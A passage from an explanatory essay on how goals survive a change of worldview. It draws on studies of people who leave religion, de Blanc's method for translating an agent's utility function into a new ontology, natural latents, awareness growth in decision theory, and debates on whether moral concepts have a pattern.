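| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 | 20% |
| Importance of spirituality | 5.77 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 26% |
| Security | 4.22 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 51% |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 | 58% |

This is nearly the reverse of the American result. The Belgian leavers had lost almost all of the believers' extra attachment to tradition, and in a regression, conformity and tradition depended on whether people currently believed, not on how their parents had raised them. The leavers seem to have kept 58 per cent of the believers' extra benevolence, but this figure is very rough because the whole gap between believers and lifelong nonbelievers is only 0.19 points. The believers were also older, with an average age of 40, compared with 25 for the lifelong nonbelievers.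 Adjusting for age and gender made the group difference in benevolence clearer and removed the one in security.

The Belgian and American studies differ not only in country but also in how they define leaving. The Belgian leavers said they no longer believed in God, while the American leavers had stopped identifying with a religion, which need not involve any change of worldview. The John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* cites a 2014 survey in which about half of Americans with no religious affiliation were still absolutely or fairly certain that God exists. A person who has left a church over its politics but still believes in God has kept most of the doctor's original reasons, so it isn't puzzling if that person also values tradition. The small Belgian study may therefore be more relevant than the large American ones to how goals survive a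 loss of *belief*.

The formula also helps interpret a study that found no residue. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a conference poster, reports a survey of 1,304 American adults that measured cooperative values such as family loyalty, heroism and deference. Former believers showed no residue in these values. But current believers didn't differ significantly from the never religious either, so B − N was close to zero and there was no difference for former believers to retain. The poster's result on spiritual well-being is stronger evidence against residue, because current believers reported less conflict between their ideals and their lives than the other groups did, and former believers resembled the never religious.

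Only 20 per cent of the former believers in that survey said they had once been deeply committed, which makes averages in this literature harder to interpret. A group can score halfway between two others because each member has kept half of something, or because some members have kept all of it and others never had it.

### Volunteering and going to church

Volunteering is a better test than a questionnaire about values because it takes time and effort, although most studies rely on self-reported hours. Their results support religious residue less strongly than the New Zealand data do.

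In *Faith and Volunteering at Midlife*, Upenieks and Schafer (2024) analysed surveys that 3,025 Americans answered about nine years apart. Participants reported how important religion had been in their childhood homes and how important it was to them as adults. Those for whom religion had always been very important scored 0.35 higher on the logarithm of hours volunteered than those for whom it had never mattered much. Those for whom it had become less important scored only 0.09 higher than the same group, about a quarter as much. The standard error was also 0.09, so the true difference could easily be zero.

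Their method may hide some residue, however. They adjusted for how much people volunteered at the first survey, when many had already drifted away from religion. If a religious upbringing had made those people lifelong volunteers, part of its effect would have shown up in that survey, and the adjustment would have removed it.

When Upenieks and Schafer added church attendance to the model, consistently religious people no longer had a lead in volunteering. Churches ask people to volunteer, often in person, and put them in touch with organisations that need help. *The impact of religious involvement on trust, volunteering, and perceived cooperativeness* (2024) also found a link with attendance, using two British panels of about 26,000 and 80,000 participants. It compared the same people at different times, which rules out fixed differences of character or upbringing as an explanation. Attending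 services more often led on average to more volunteering, though the effect was mostly confined to Anglicans and other Protestants.

If attending services is much of the reason religious people volunteer, those who stop attending should volunteer less, even if they care as much as before. *Philanthropic Giving and Volunteering Among Religious Disaffiliates* (2024), an analysis of American survey data, found that people who were religious at 16 and later left gave less money, gave less often and were less likely to have volunteered recently than people who had stayed. The doctor might likewise still want to give a tenth of her income to the poor but give less simply because nobody passes her a collection plate.

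In *Civic Lessons That Last?*, Lim and Wiertz (2024) used the same survey of young Americans as Schwadel and colleagues to separate the effects of attending services from those of identifying with a religion. Attending services in youth increased adult volunteering only for religious groups' activities, mostly because it made people more religious as adults. Identifying with a religion in youth also affected volunteering in other ways, and its effect on secular volunteering may persist in adults who are no longer religious. This is probably the best evidence that religion can leave people with a lasting motive to help others, rather than just a connection to a church that recruits volunteers.

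### Fear of a hell one no longer believes in

People also keep beliefs they would rather be rid of. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) compared current, former and never believers in *To Hell With the Devil*, a preregistered study of 925 people. Former believers were more likely than the never religious to believe in hell and the devil, and some did so even though they no longer believed in God. Among participants generally, such beliefs were associated with superstition and with seeing patterns that weren't there.

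In the doctor's file, the belief in hell would have been removed along with the belief in heaven, since both rested on scripture. A former believer who still half expects damnation has kept a belief after losing the support for it, probably without a considered decision. The same could be true of the values people keep after leaving a religion, including the admirable ones.

In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, Grupa and Zarzycka (2025) interviewed five teenagers who had left the Catholic Church. All five described fear or distress at the start. One said that the idea of going to hell "stuck with me and was terrifying". Another said the feelings faded after he noticed that nothing terrible had happened in his life.

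The researchers then gave questionnaires to 602 pupils in central Poland in three rounds, six months apart, and 268 pupils completed all three. Each extra point on a deconversion scale from 0 to 3 was associated with about 0.38 points more anxiety on a scale from 1 to 4. The link was stronger among pupils to whom religion was central. It seemed to weaken over the year, but this change was not quite statistically significant (p = .060). The model explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in anxiety.

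The pupils' scores were also surprisingly unstable. The questionnaire measured anxiety as a lasting trait, yet scores in the first round correlated only 0.13 with the same pupils' scores six months later and −0.02 with those after a year. For the importance of religion in their lives, the correlations were 0.13 and −0.04. Teenagers are unlikely to change that much in a year. One possible explanation is that the researchers matched many questionnaires to the wrong pupils. If so, the study describes the group at three points in time but shows little about how any one pupil changed. It also measured anxiety, not values, so it can show at most that a feeling may outlast a belief.

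### People who were already different

People who leave a religion may have differed from other believers all along. Harry Hui and colleagues gave the same questionnaires to Chinese Protestants six times over three years. Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, reports that 188 of the more than 600 participants stopped describing themselves as Protestants during the study. While they were still Protestants, these 188 valued tradition, conformity and benevolence less than the other participants did, and self-direction, hedonism and power more.

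So a stairstep could appear without anybody's values changing. For example, lasting believers might score 6 on tradition, the never religious 3, and future leavers 4.5 while they still believe. If the leavers stay at 4.5 after leaving, the formula gives a retained share of 50 per cent, although each of them has kept everything. Such selection makes the formula understate how much individuals keep. It also makes religion a less likely source of what they kept, since it had influenced these people least or they had brought their own values to it.

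A few long-term studies have measured the same people before and after they left their religion. In *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion*, Chen and Streib assessed a group of 502 Germans and Americans on average eight years before and eight years after the participants reported whether they had left their childhood religion. The leavers were less religious than the stayers before, during and after leaving. The researchers saw some signs that leavers kept traces of their former religion, but a general drift towards religious indifference seemed to offset this.

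Political views moved in the opposite direction from what residue would predict. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combined eight samples totaling 11,017 people from three countries. Former believers were more liberal than current believers and, when the researchers pooled the adult samples, more liberal than people who had never been religious. In one sample of 1,857 young people surveyed repeatedly, leaving religion predicted a more liberal outlook later. Perhaps people who leave partly because they dislike a church's politics keep reacting against those politics.

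Another difficulty is that believers and nonbelievers live in the same societies. A lifelong atheist in Ohio has Christian neighbours, Christian holidays and laws that Christians largely wrote. Ståhl compared believers and disbelievers in the United States and in Sweden, one of the least religious countries in the world, in studies with 429 and 4,193 participants. In both countries disbelievers cared less about loyalty, authority and purity, but differed little from believers on care and fairness. This could mean that care and fairness don't depend on religion at all, or that everyone learns them from a culture shaped by religion. Sweden was Lutheran for centuries, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the doctor will probably keep her goal of healing, since the people around her will go on approving of it.

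### Why a goal might persist

The simplest explanation is that the person always had other reasons for the goal, as the doctor did for healing. But this can't explain everything people keep, because they also keep habits and fears for which they seem to have had no reason besides the religion.

In the article from the John Templeton Foundation, Van Tongeren offers three explanations for why people keep parts of a religion after leaving it. Religion gives people a way of interpreting the world that is hard to shake off, it gives them habits, and it gives them friends whom they often keep. He knows former believers who still pause before a meal as if waiting for someone to say grace. The evidence on church attendance supports the explanation about friends, at least for volunteering. These explanations also fit the way religion's influence fades after people leave, since habits weaken and people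 move away.

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a more general theory, the *functional autonomy of motives* (1937), in which a motive can begin as a means to something else and later become independent of it. In one of his examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. His need for wages started the longing but no longer sustains it. In the terms used here, an instrumental goal has become a terminal one. If this had happened to the doctor's Sabbath, her file would be out of date, because it would still list the day of rest as a means to heaven when she had come to want it for itself.

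John Stuart Mill had said much the same about virtue in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He observed that people first want money for what it buys, and that some come to want it even if they never spend it. He thought virtue began in a similar way, as a means to pleasure and protection from pain, and that people who associate it with these for long enough come to want it as part of their happiness. So a child who tells the truth to avoid hell may become an adult who would be ashamed to lie even if there were no hell.

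In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill describes a crisis he had at the age of twenty. He still believed that improving mankind was the right aim, but he had lost his desire for it and realised that achieving it would give him no joy. He blamed his training in analysis, which he thought tended to wear away feelings that rested only on association. If he was right, goals that rest only on association may be especially fragile in people who examine their beliefs closely, as many who lose their faith do.

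Allport's theory of functional autonomy fits with people keeping things they no longer have a use for, but it does little to predict which things they keep. It doesn't explain why the Belgian leavers kept a modest share of their parents' conformity and almost none of their parents' attachment to tradition. The decay in the American data also fits poorly with a motive that has become fully self-sustaining.

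Kaj Sotala, a writer on psychology and AI, has suggested that most changes of worldview leave a person's core values unchanged because those values are feelings, such as feeling loved or despised, safe or threatened, competent or useless. On his account, separate systems in the mind compute these feelings from patterns in experience, perhaps starting from something as simple as an infant's urge to make its caregivers smile. He guesses that these systems are fairly well isolated from a person's other beliefs, because it would be dangerous if people could argue themselves into feeling loved while everyone around them was planning to kill them. A worldview then helps people predict how to get more of the good feelings, and someone who loses one worldview can build another for the same purpose.

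This would explain how someone in an ontological crisis can choose a new worldview even though their old goals no longer make sense. It also fits the Polish teenager rather well. His fear outlasted his belief but faded once he had lived for a while without being punished, as one would expect of a feeling that responds more to experience than to argument.

Sotala suggests that a person optimises a feeling rather than a state of the world. But the doctor wants her patients to recover, and feeling competent would be no substitute for that. He could reply that the feeling trained her to want their recovery. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any conduct can serve a need to feel safe or loved, including staying in a church, leaving it, and founding another.

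### Keeping a goal without having a reason for it

Suppose two former believers both still give away a tenth of their income. One has decided that a fixed share keeps her from making excuses to give less. The other has never got round to cancelling the payments. Only the first has re-grounded her goal, but they would give the same answer if asked how much they donate, and perhaps if asked how much they value generosity. The scales behind the stairstep measure how strongly people hold a value, not what reason, if any, they now have for it.

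Strong feeling is not a sign that there is a reason, either. People sometimes remain certain that an act is wrong after running out of arguments against it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding, and Polynesian islanders kept taboos that they could not explain to European visitors. The former believer who never cancelled the payments might be just as attached to them. She still gives though she no longer believes that God commands it, and if someone asked her why she gives a tenth and not a twentieth, she might have no answer.

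## Translating goals into new concepts

The former believer who never cancelled her donations has lost her reason for the goal, but she still understands it, because she knows what money is and who is poor. An agent whose concepts have changed first has to work out what its goal means in the new terms, which is sometimes easy.

### What heat turned out to be

Arbital suggests a default rule for the imaginary species that valued warmth and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When X turns out to consist of Y, the species should feel about Y as it felt about X, unless it finds a reason not to. If it preferred a warm summer to a cold winter, it goes on preferring the warm summer. It can apply the rule without knowing why it valued warmth.

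Physics can't supply this rule. Physicists can show that heat is nothing more than moving particles, but concluding that warmth is worthless requires a further premise, that only a basic ingredient of the universe could be worth having. Arbital describes two creatures that have adjusted to the discovery. One no longer cares about warmth and doesn't miss it, while the other values moving particles the way it used to value warmth. Both are content to stay as they are, so a confused member of the species can't decide which to imitate just by trying to be consistent. Arbital appeals instead to the intuitions that the confused member still has. It also recommends imagining a childhood in which everyone knew what heat was and nobody was upset about it. Someone who grew up like that would probably value warm baths.

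This thought experiment works well for heat because moving particles do everything that heat was supposed to do. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and fast particles pass on their speed when they collide with slow ones. Heat melts ice, and water molecules that vibrate fast enough break the bonds that hold ice together. The experiment is less helpful with heaven, since a child who grew up knowing there was no heaven might never have wanted to go there.

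The default rule also gives a less certain answer when one concept splits in two. Suppose the species had counted both fireplaces and chili peppers as warm. A pepper sets off some of the same nerve endings as a fire but doesn't raise the temperature of the room. By default, both kinds of warmth inherit the old value, and every old ranking stays the same. But these creatures wanted the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. They may decide that peppers never gave them what they wanted and rank a spicy meal in a cold room lower, even though it tastes the same.

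### A map from the new ontology to the old

Physicists took a long time to find the match between heat and moving particles. De Blanc wanted a procedure to find such matches automatically. His agent has a utility function U on the states of its old ontology O₀ and now believes in a new ontology O₁. It needs a translation map φ that takes each new state to an old one. The agent then gives each new state the utility of the corresponding old state.

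The map often can't pick out a single old state, so it gives a probability to each. The new utility is then an average of old ones:

U₁(n) = Σₒ φ(o | n) · U(o)

Here n is a state in the new ontology, o runs over the states in the old one, and φ(o | n) is the probability that n corresponds to o.

De Blanc set three requirements for the map:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states.
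2. If the two models have the same structure, it should match each state with its double.
3. If they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to such a matching.

He expected the third requirement to matter most in practice. Both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

By structure he meant what the agent's actions do and what its sensors detect. Each model has a finite number of states. For every action a, a table Tᵃ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc also used a second map, here called ψ, which goes from the old states to the new ones. The best pair of maps is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

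Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The first term tests whether the old model can replace the new one. The agent starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old ontology with φ, uses the old model to predict what action a will do, and translates the prediction back with ψ. It compares the result with the new model's prediction. The second term does the same for sensor readings, and the last two terms repeat both tests in the opposite direction.

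D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For probabilities p and an approximation q, it is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two are identical and large when q gives a low probability to something that is likely under p. De Blanc adds up the divergences for all the starting states.

### Four places become five

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, stays where it is if it walks into an end wall, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five places.

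His program started from random maps and kept making small improvements until it could find no more. It sometimes got stuck on a poor solution, so he ran it ten times and took the best result. The table shows the map, the utilities for the agent's goal and, for comparison, those for a different agent that had valued the four old places at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New place | Corresponding old place | Goal: stand at the right end | Goal: get as far right as possible |
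|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability of about ½ each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The translation preserves the original goal exactly. The right end has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0, as most people would expect.

The map is much less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent is at the third of the five places and steps right, which certainly takes it to the fourth. If it makes the same prediction through the old model, it gives the fourth place a probability of only 36 per cent and the right end 50 per cent. When a state is translated into the other ontology and back, both ends return as themselves, but the new middle place does so only 28 per cent of the time. De Blanc described these round trips as close to perfect, which seems to overstate their accuracy. The goal survived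 because it concerned a place that the sensors can identify.

The translation preserves the other agent's goal less well. The agent used to gain 1 unit of utility from every step to the right, but now it gains only half a unit from each of the two middle steps. Suppose each step takes 0.7 units of effort. In the old corridor, going from the second place to the right end took two steps, which gained 2 units of utility for 1.4 units of effort, so the journey was worth making. In the new corridor, the same journey still gains 2 units but takes three steps and 2.1 units of effort, so the agent stays where it is.

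De Blanc's method can't give the fifth place a utility of 4, even though that value might seem appropriate for an agent that likes to be far to the right. The utility of a new state is always an average of old utilities, so no new state can be better than the best old one or worse than the worst, even if it offers a new kind of good.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes far too long to run on large models. It is far from able to handle a change from classical to quantum physics.

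### Concepts that a later theory must be able to express

De Blanc's agent already has both ontologies when it looks for a map between them. But someone choosing a goal today would like to know which concepts will still make sense in a theory nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about this in *Natural Latents*.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob may explain what they see using completely different hidden variables, but each has a variable that fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice could be a scientist today and Bob a scientist two hundred years from now. When can Alice be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers?

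The answer is that her variable must be a *natural latent*, which means that it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows the variable, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** one can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. If two parts of the gas are some distance apart, measuring either one is enough to find the temperature, so redundancy holds. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one part reveal practically nothing about those in the other, so mediation holds too.

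The conditions are enough because Bob's variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's variable, since she can work out its value from either one. So Bob's variable determines the value of hers.

The conditions are also necessary. Bob can use any variable that accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂, including X₁ itself, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, she must be able to work out her variable from X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so she must be able to work it out from X₂ alone as well.

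The theorem still holds roughly when its conditions hold roughly. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a woman who tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, the second batch of tosses almost always shows which side came up more often in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that anything that fully explains the connection between the two batches, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

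This offers some hope for de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent, which could no longer tell whether its region was warm once it adopted quantum physics. If its new model makes the same predictions about different parts of the region and explains why they agree, the model must contain enough information to determine the temperature, even if it never refers to atoms. The agent's difficulty came from how its designers defined temperature.

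Some of the doctor's concepts probably pass the same test. If a patient has malaria, a blood sample from either arm will usually reveal it, and the infection explains why the two samples agree. A later theory of disease that predicts the samples equally well should therefore be able to express what she meant by malaria. The theorem gives her no such assurance about a patient's salvation, because she had no two observations that would each have revealed it. It may still be possible to translate that concept.

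The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but people who lose their faith change some of theirs. The doctor, for example, used to predict that she would see her dead patients again. The theorem can therefore guarantee a translation only for the parts of the world about which her predictions haven't changed. Even there, natural latents don't always exist, and proving that a translation exists doesn't provide a way to find it.

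### Possibilities the agent had never considered

Decision theorists have studied a related case, in which an agent keeps its old concepts but becomes aware of new possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give Columbus as an example. He had presumably considered that he might drown, turn back or reach India, but he couldn't have considered that he might discover a new continent.

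In Karni and Vierø's model, an agent starts with a set of actions and a set of consequences, and a state of the world specifies which consequence each action would have. Two actions and two consequences give four possible states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. Karni and Vierø propose that the agent should still rank gambles on the old consequences as it did before and keep the relative probabilities of the old states.

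Suppose the doctor treats malaria with quinine and thinks a patient has a 60 per cent chance of recovering, a 30 per cent chance of staying ill and a 10 per cent chance of dying. She then learns that quinine can cause deafness, which had never occurred to her, and gives this outcome a probability of 20 per cent. The other three probabilities shrink in proportion, to 48, 24 and 8 per cent. She still thinks recovery is twice as likely as continued illness, and she is as willing as before to accept a small risk of death for a good chance of recovery.

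The theory doesn't specify the 20 per cent probability of deafness or how bad deafness is. So it has no ceiling like the one in de Blanc's method, and a new consequence may be better or worse than anything she had imagined. But she has to supply the value of that consequence herself.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule about probabilities isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Somebody then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This new possibility reasonably makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, which changes the ratio between two old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson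 conclude that there is no general way to change one's beliefs as little as possible when awareness grows, because a new possibility can alter how the old ones bear on one another.

Other theorists have tried to repair the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, suggests that the agent should revise its list of possibilities before extending its beliefs to cover them. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states the agent had thought possible, which makes their version more relevant to a loss of faith. Schipper (2025) goes further and lets an agent that wasn't fully certain of its old probabilities abandon them altogether.

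All of this concerns beliefs more than goals. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, take an agent's basic values as given. They argue that an agent shouldn't expect to reverse a preference merely because it becomes aware of more possibilities. For example, if it expects to prefer staying at home once it has thought of everything, it should prefer staying at home now. But they set aside experiences that transform a person's fundamental values, and losing a religion may well be such an experience.

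### When there is nothing to match

So far, the old concept has corresponded to something in the new ontology. But nothing in the doctor's new ontology corresponds to heaven, and de Blanc's method could badly mislead her about this.

A very crude version of her old worldview has only two states, being alive and being in heaven. People pass from the first to the second and never come back, and the sensors of the living detect nothing there. Her new worldview also has two states, being alive and being dead. People pass from the first to the second at the same rate as in the old model, never come back, and are equally undetectable afterwards. The two models have exactly the same structure, so de Blanc's second requirement matches heaven with death, and all the value she had placed on heaven transfers to death.

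A richer model would make the match less perfect, because she expected joy and reunions in heaven and doesn't expect them in death. But the method always selects the best available map, however bad, and a map has to send every state somewhere, so the method can't leave heaven without a counterpart. The agent could treat a large remaining mismatch as a warning, though de Blanc didn't say how large would be too large. Someone who had defined goodness as whatever God wants would face the same difficulty.

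The doctor could also refuse to translate and go on valuing what she valued before. In *Science-informed normativity*, Richard Ngo considers someone who no longer thinks "soul" is a meaningful concept but still claims to value people's souls. He expects most people to call this irrational. That criticism is fair when someone thinks the word has no meaning, but the doctor can think that "heaven" is a meaningful word for a place that doesn't exist, so she can go on wishing for it without contradicting herself.

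### More than one reasonable translation

The new middle place in the corridor resembled two of the old places equally, and the program gave each about half the probability. Averages like this don't always make sense.

Ngo describes two people who believe that coercion is wrong and make considerable sacrifices to avoid coercing others. Both then come to think of the mind as a collection of parts that want different things, such as a career, friendships and a clear conscience. They must now decide whether it is coercion when one part makes the others comply by producing a strong feeling of guilt. One decides that the rule covers only other people, and keeps forcing himself to obey it. The other decides that coercion inside the mind is wrong too, and stops letting her conscience force the other parts to comply. They began with almost the same values and now live quite differently. Neither has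 misunderstood the old concept, because it had never had to cover such a case. Counting guilt as half a case of coercion would be no better justified than either of their answers.

A translation can also change an agent's priorities even when it seems entirely natural. Ngo's example is an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and comes to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. On this view, the egoist has no single future self, only people who are him to a greater or lesser extent. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist will start to care somewhat about people who are partly him.

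Suppose the egoist now weights each person's pleasure by the degree to which that person is him. He can have 10 units of pleasure today, or give 30 units to somebody who will have 40 per cent of his memories and character.

| | 10 units for himself today | 30 units for the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Value while identity was all or nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Value after he accepts Parfit's view | 10 | 12 |

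He used to keep the pleasure and now gives it away. The new rule gives the same results as the old one whenever identity is all or nothing, so he can reasonably claim that he has only stated his old goal more accurately. The same weighting could make him neglect his own old age. If he thinks he will be only 40 per cent himself at eighty, 30 units of pleasure at that age are now worth 12 to him instead of 30.

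But he could have translated the goal differently, by deciding to care fully about whoever is most like him at any given time and not at all about anyone else. His priorities would then have hardly changed. This rule also leads to the same choices as the old one whenever identity is all or nothing. He can't work out which rule he had been following from his past choices, because as he saw the world when he made them, both rules always led to the same choice.

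Ngo thinks the interesting question about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, is how far people's values converge as their ontologies improve. The egoist's values have moved a little closer to those of a utilitarian who wants everyone to be happy and whose values Parfit's argument barely affects, while the two opponents of coercion have moved apart. Ngo notes that how far values converge depends on which translations count as reasonable, because an agent that was free to pretend it still had its old ontology could keep any values, whatever it discovered.

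### Do moral concepts follow a pattern?

An agent can find a counterpart for heat because hot things have something in common that physicists can describe without mentioning anyone's feelings. Some philosophers doubt that this is true of moral concepts. Kicking a dog, ignoring a shy child's greeting, and reading out a dead man's debts at his funeral are all cruel, but a description of the movements and sounds involved would reveal no similarity between them. A person who knows what cruelty is can easily add to the list, but it is unclear whether anyone else could.

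The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that people who don't share a moral outlook may be unable to work out which acts its words apply to. He accepted that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, but pointed out that the acts to which a moral word applies needn't have anything in common that one could see without the moral outlook. Philosophers now call this idea *shapelessness*. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that philosophers must accept it if they believe that words like "cruel" don't divide into a neutral description and a separate judgement. If McDowell is right, an agent without a moral outlook couldn't draw up a translation map for cruelty, however much it knew about the movements of dogs and children.

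Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, defend the opposite view. They begin with how plain facts change people's moral judgements. Someone hears that a friend broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. It seems right once they learn that he did it to save a life, then wrong again once they learn that many more people died as a result. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be a pattern connecting such facts with the judgements. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases broadly as others do. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described, learners would have nothing to pick up from the examples.

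McDowell's supporters can answer that human learners already dislike pain and humiliation, and extend the list of cruel acts by noticing what they would mind. A creature without those reactions might see the same examples and learn nothing. This is plausible, but human reactions are also part of nature. In the worst case, the pattern consists of whatever makes human beings react in that way. There would then be a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim, but one couldn't find it while ignoring what people care about, as McDowell claims.

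The case for shapelessness is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen defended is that moral concepts are shapeless for all we know, and he replies that they also might not be. He also doubts that morality is special here. The things people call pains or beliefs may have nothing in common that can be described without psychological terms, and philosophers of mind don't usually draw dramatic conclusions from that.

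The outcome of this dispute may not matter much for an agent that has to translate its goals. Even if a pattern exists, it is of little use to an agent that has seen a few hundred examples if describing it takes a million pages. Arbital gives the example of a cancer drug's side effects. "All side effects" is a short description in the language of biology, but "the side effects that matter" might need a very long one, because which effects matter depends on the details of human concerns. People underestimate its length because they already have those concerns, so the category looks simple to them.

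### Is a frozen brain a person?

The frozen brain from Arbital's example shows how this can go wrong in practice. Besides rocks and shoes, the programmers had given their system cats as an example of things that are not people. Here are three features that the system might have used to draw the line:

| | Alice | Cat | Rock | Frozen brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is warm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can talk | Yes | No | No | No |
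| Stores a human being's memories | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| **The programmers' label** | Person | Not a person | Not a person | None |

The cat shows that warmth isn't enough. But "can talk" and "stores a human being's memories" fit the labels equally well, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help to decide between them, because in everyday life the two features nearly always occur together. The brain is one of the few objects that may store a human being's memories but can't talk, so a system that had learned to look for speech would give it the same label as the rocks.

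Better biology wouldn't settle the matter. As Arbital explains, a new case like this can raise considerations that didn't matter in the earlier ones. People could tell Alice from a shoe without asking whether a person must be conscious now or whether it is enough that she might be conscious again.

Before she lost her faith, the doctor would have asked whether the soul had left the brain. That question had a yes-or-no answer, even if she couldn't find it out. Now she has to decide what she cared about when she cared about people, and her file of reasons doesn't help. The only reason for healing that survived is that she hates to see people suffer, and a frozen brain doesn't suffer. If that were all she cared about, she could let it thaw. If she hesitates, she must also care about something she never wrote down, perhaps that a person with memories and plans should have the chance to go on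 living.

Arbital recommends presuming that a frozen brain is a person until somebody shows otherwise. The programmers had told their system to check with its users about chimpanzees, dolphins and the system itself, but hadn't thought of frozen brains. A system confident in its translation would have no reason to ask about them.

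## Giving a goal up, finding a substitute, or returning to the original concern

The doctor's hesitation over the frozen brain suggested that she cared about something she had never put into words. She may also have to give up an *explicit moral theory*, a stated account of what makes things right. Suppose that as a student she adopted *divine command theory*, which holds that an act is right if God commands it, wrong if God forbids it, and neither if God has given no command about it. If this theory is true and there is no God, nothing is right or wrong, and healing the sick is no more right than poisoning them.

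### Three responses

Arbital sets out three ways she could respond. She could keep the theory and accept what follows from it, which Arbital describes as wailing in horror at a gap that nothing can fill. She could look for the thing most like God and obey that. Or she could drop the theory and return to her *pretheoretic attitudes*, the feelings and intuitions she had before she adopted any theory.

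A doctor who despairs after she stops believing in God still believes that only God could make anything right, though she may not realize she has kept this part of her religion. Without that belief, she could grieve for the God she had hoped to meet and still see a point in treating her patients.

In the nineteenth century the French philosopher Auguste Comte founded a Religion of Humanity as a substitute for Christianity, with priests, sacraments, and a calendar of great men in place of the saints. The biologist T. H. Huxley called it "Catholicism minus Christianity." A full substitute for the doctor's God is hard to find, because that God was perfectly good, knew everything and gave commands. A church gives commands but makes mistakes, while an imaginary observer who is perfectly kind and well informed makes no mistakes but has never commanded anyone. She can't use divine command theory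 to choose between them, because on that theory kindness is right only if God commands it. If she picks the observer for its kindness, she must already care about kindness, and she could act on that directly.

The third response is to return to the original concern. Suppose she remembers being upset when her little brother burned his hand, years before she had heard of divine commands. On Arbital's account, a believer like her starts with feelings of this kind, comes to believe in God, reacts emotionally to that belief, and builds a theory on it. Going back means retracing those steps to the point before the mistake. Similarly, someone who had valued warmth as a form of caloric fluid could go on valuing warmth and wouldn't need to start valuing electricity as the nearest surviving fluid.

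Believers do seem to have attitudes of this kind. In the early 1990s the psychologists Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel questioned Christian and Jewish children, some of them from very strict communities, about acts their religion forbade. Most of the children thought that if God had made no rule against either act, working on the Sabbath would be all right but stealing would still be wrong. When the doctor went through the reasons for her goals, she found much the same division between those that depended on a religious rule and those that didn't.

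### Is there a mistake to go back past?

Going back is attractive for the doctor because her theory depended on a factual mistake. Arbital contrasts her with Alice, who believes in private property. Alice began with an ordinary sense of ownership and a feeling that people deserve rewards for their efforts. Her parents told her, truthfully, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. She came to believe that property may change hands only by consent. Then she realized that property consists of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with an atmosphere that belongs to everyone, which made her wonder whether anybody can own an atom.

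Alice has the same three options. She could give up on ownership. She could restate her theory in terms of atoms, saying that she owns a changing stock of carbon and not worrying about the details. Or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward. But she has no obvious reason to start again, since she didn't rely on a false belief about atoms to reach her theory. She can move the whole theory into the new ontology with its internal links intact, whereas divine command theory would need major changes to fit a world without God.

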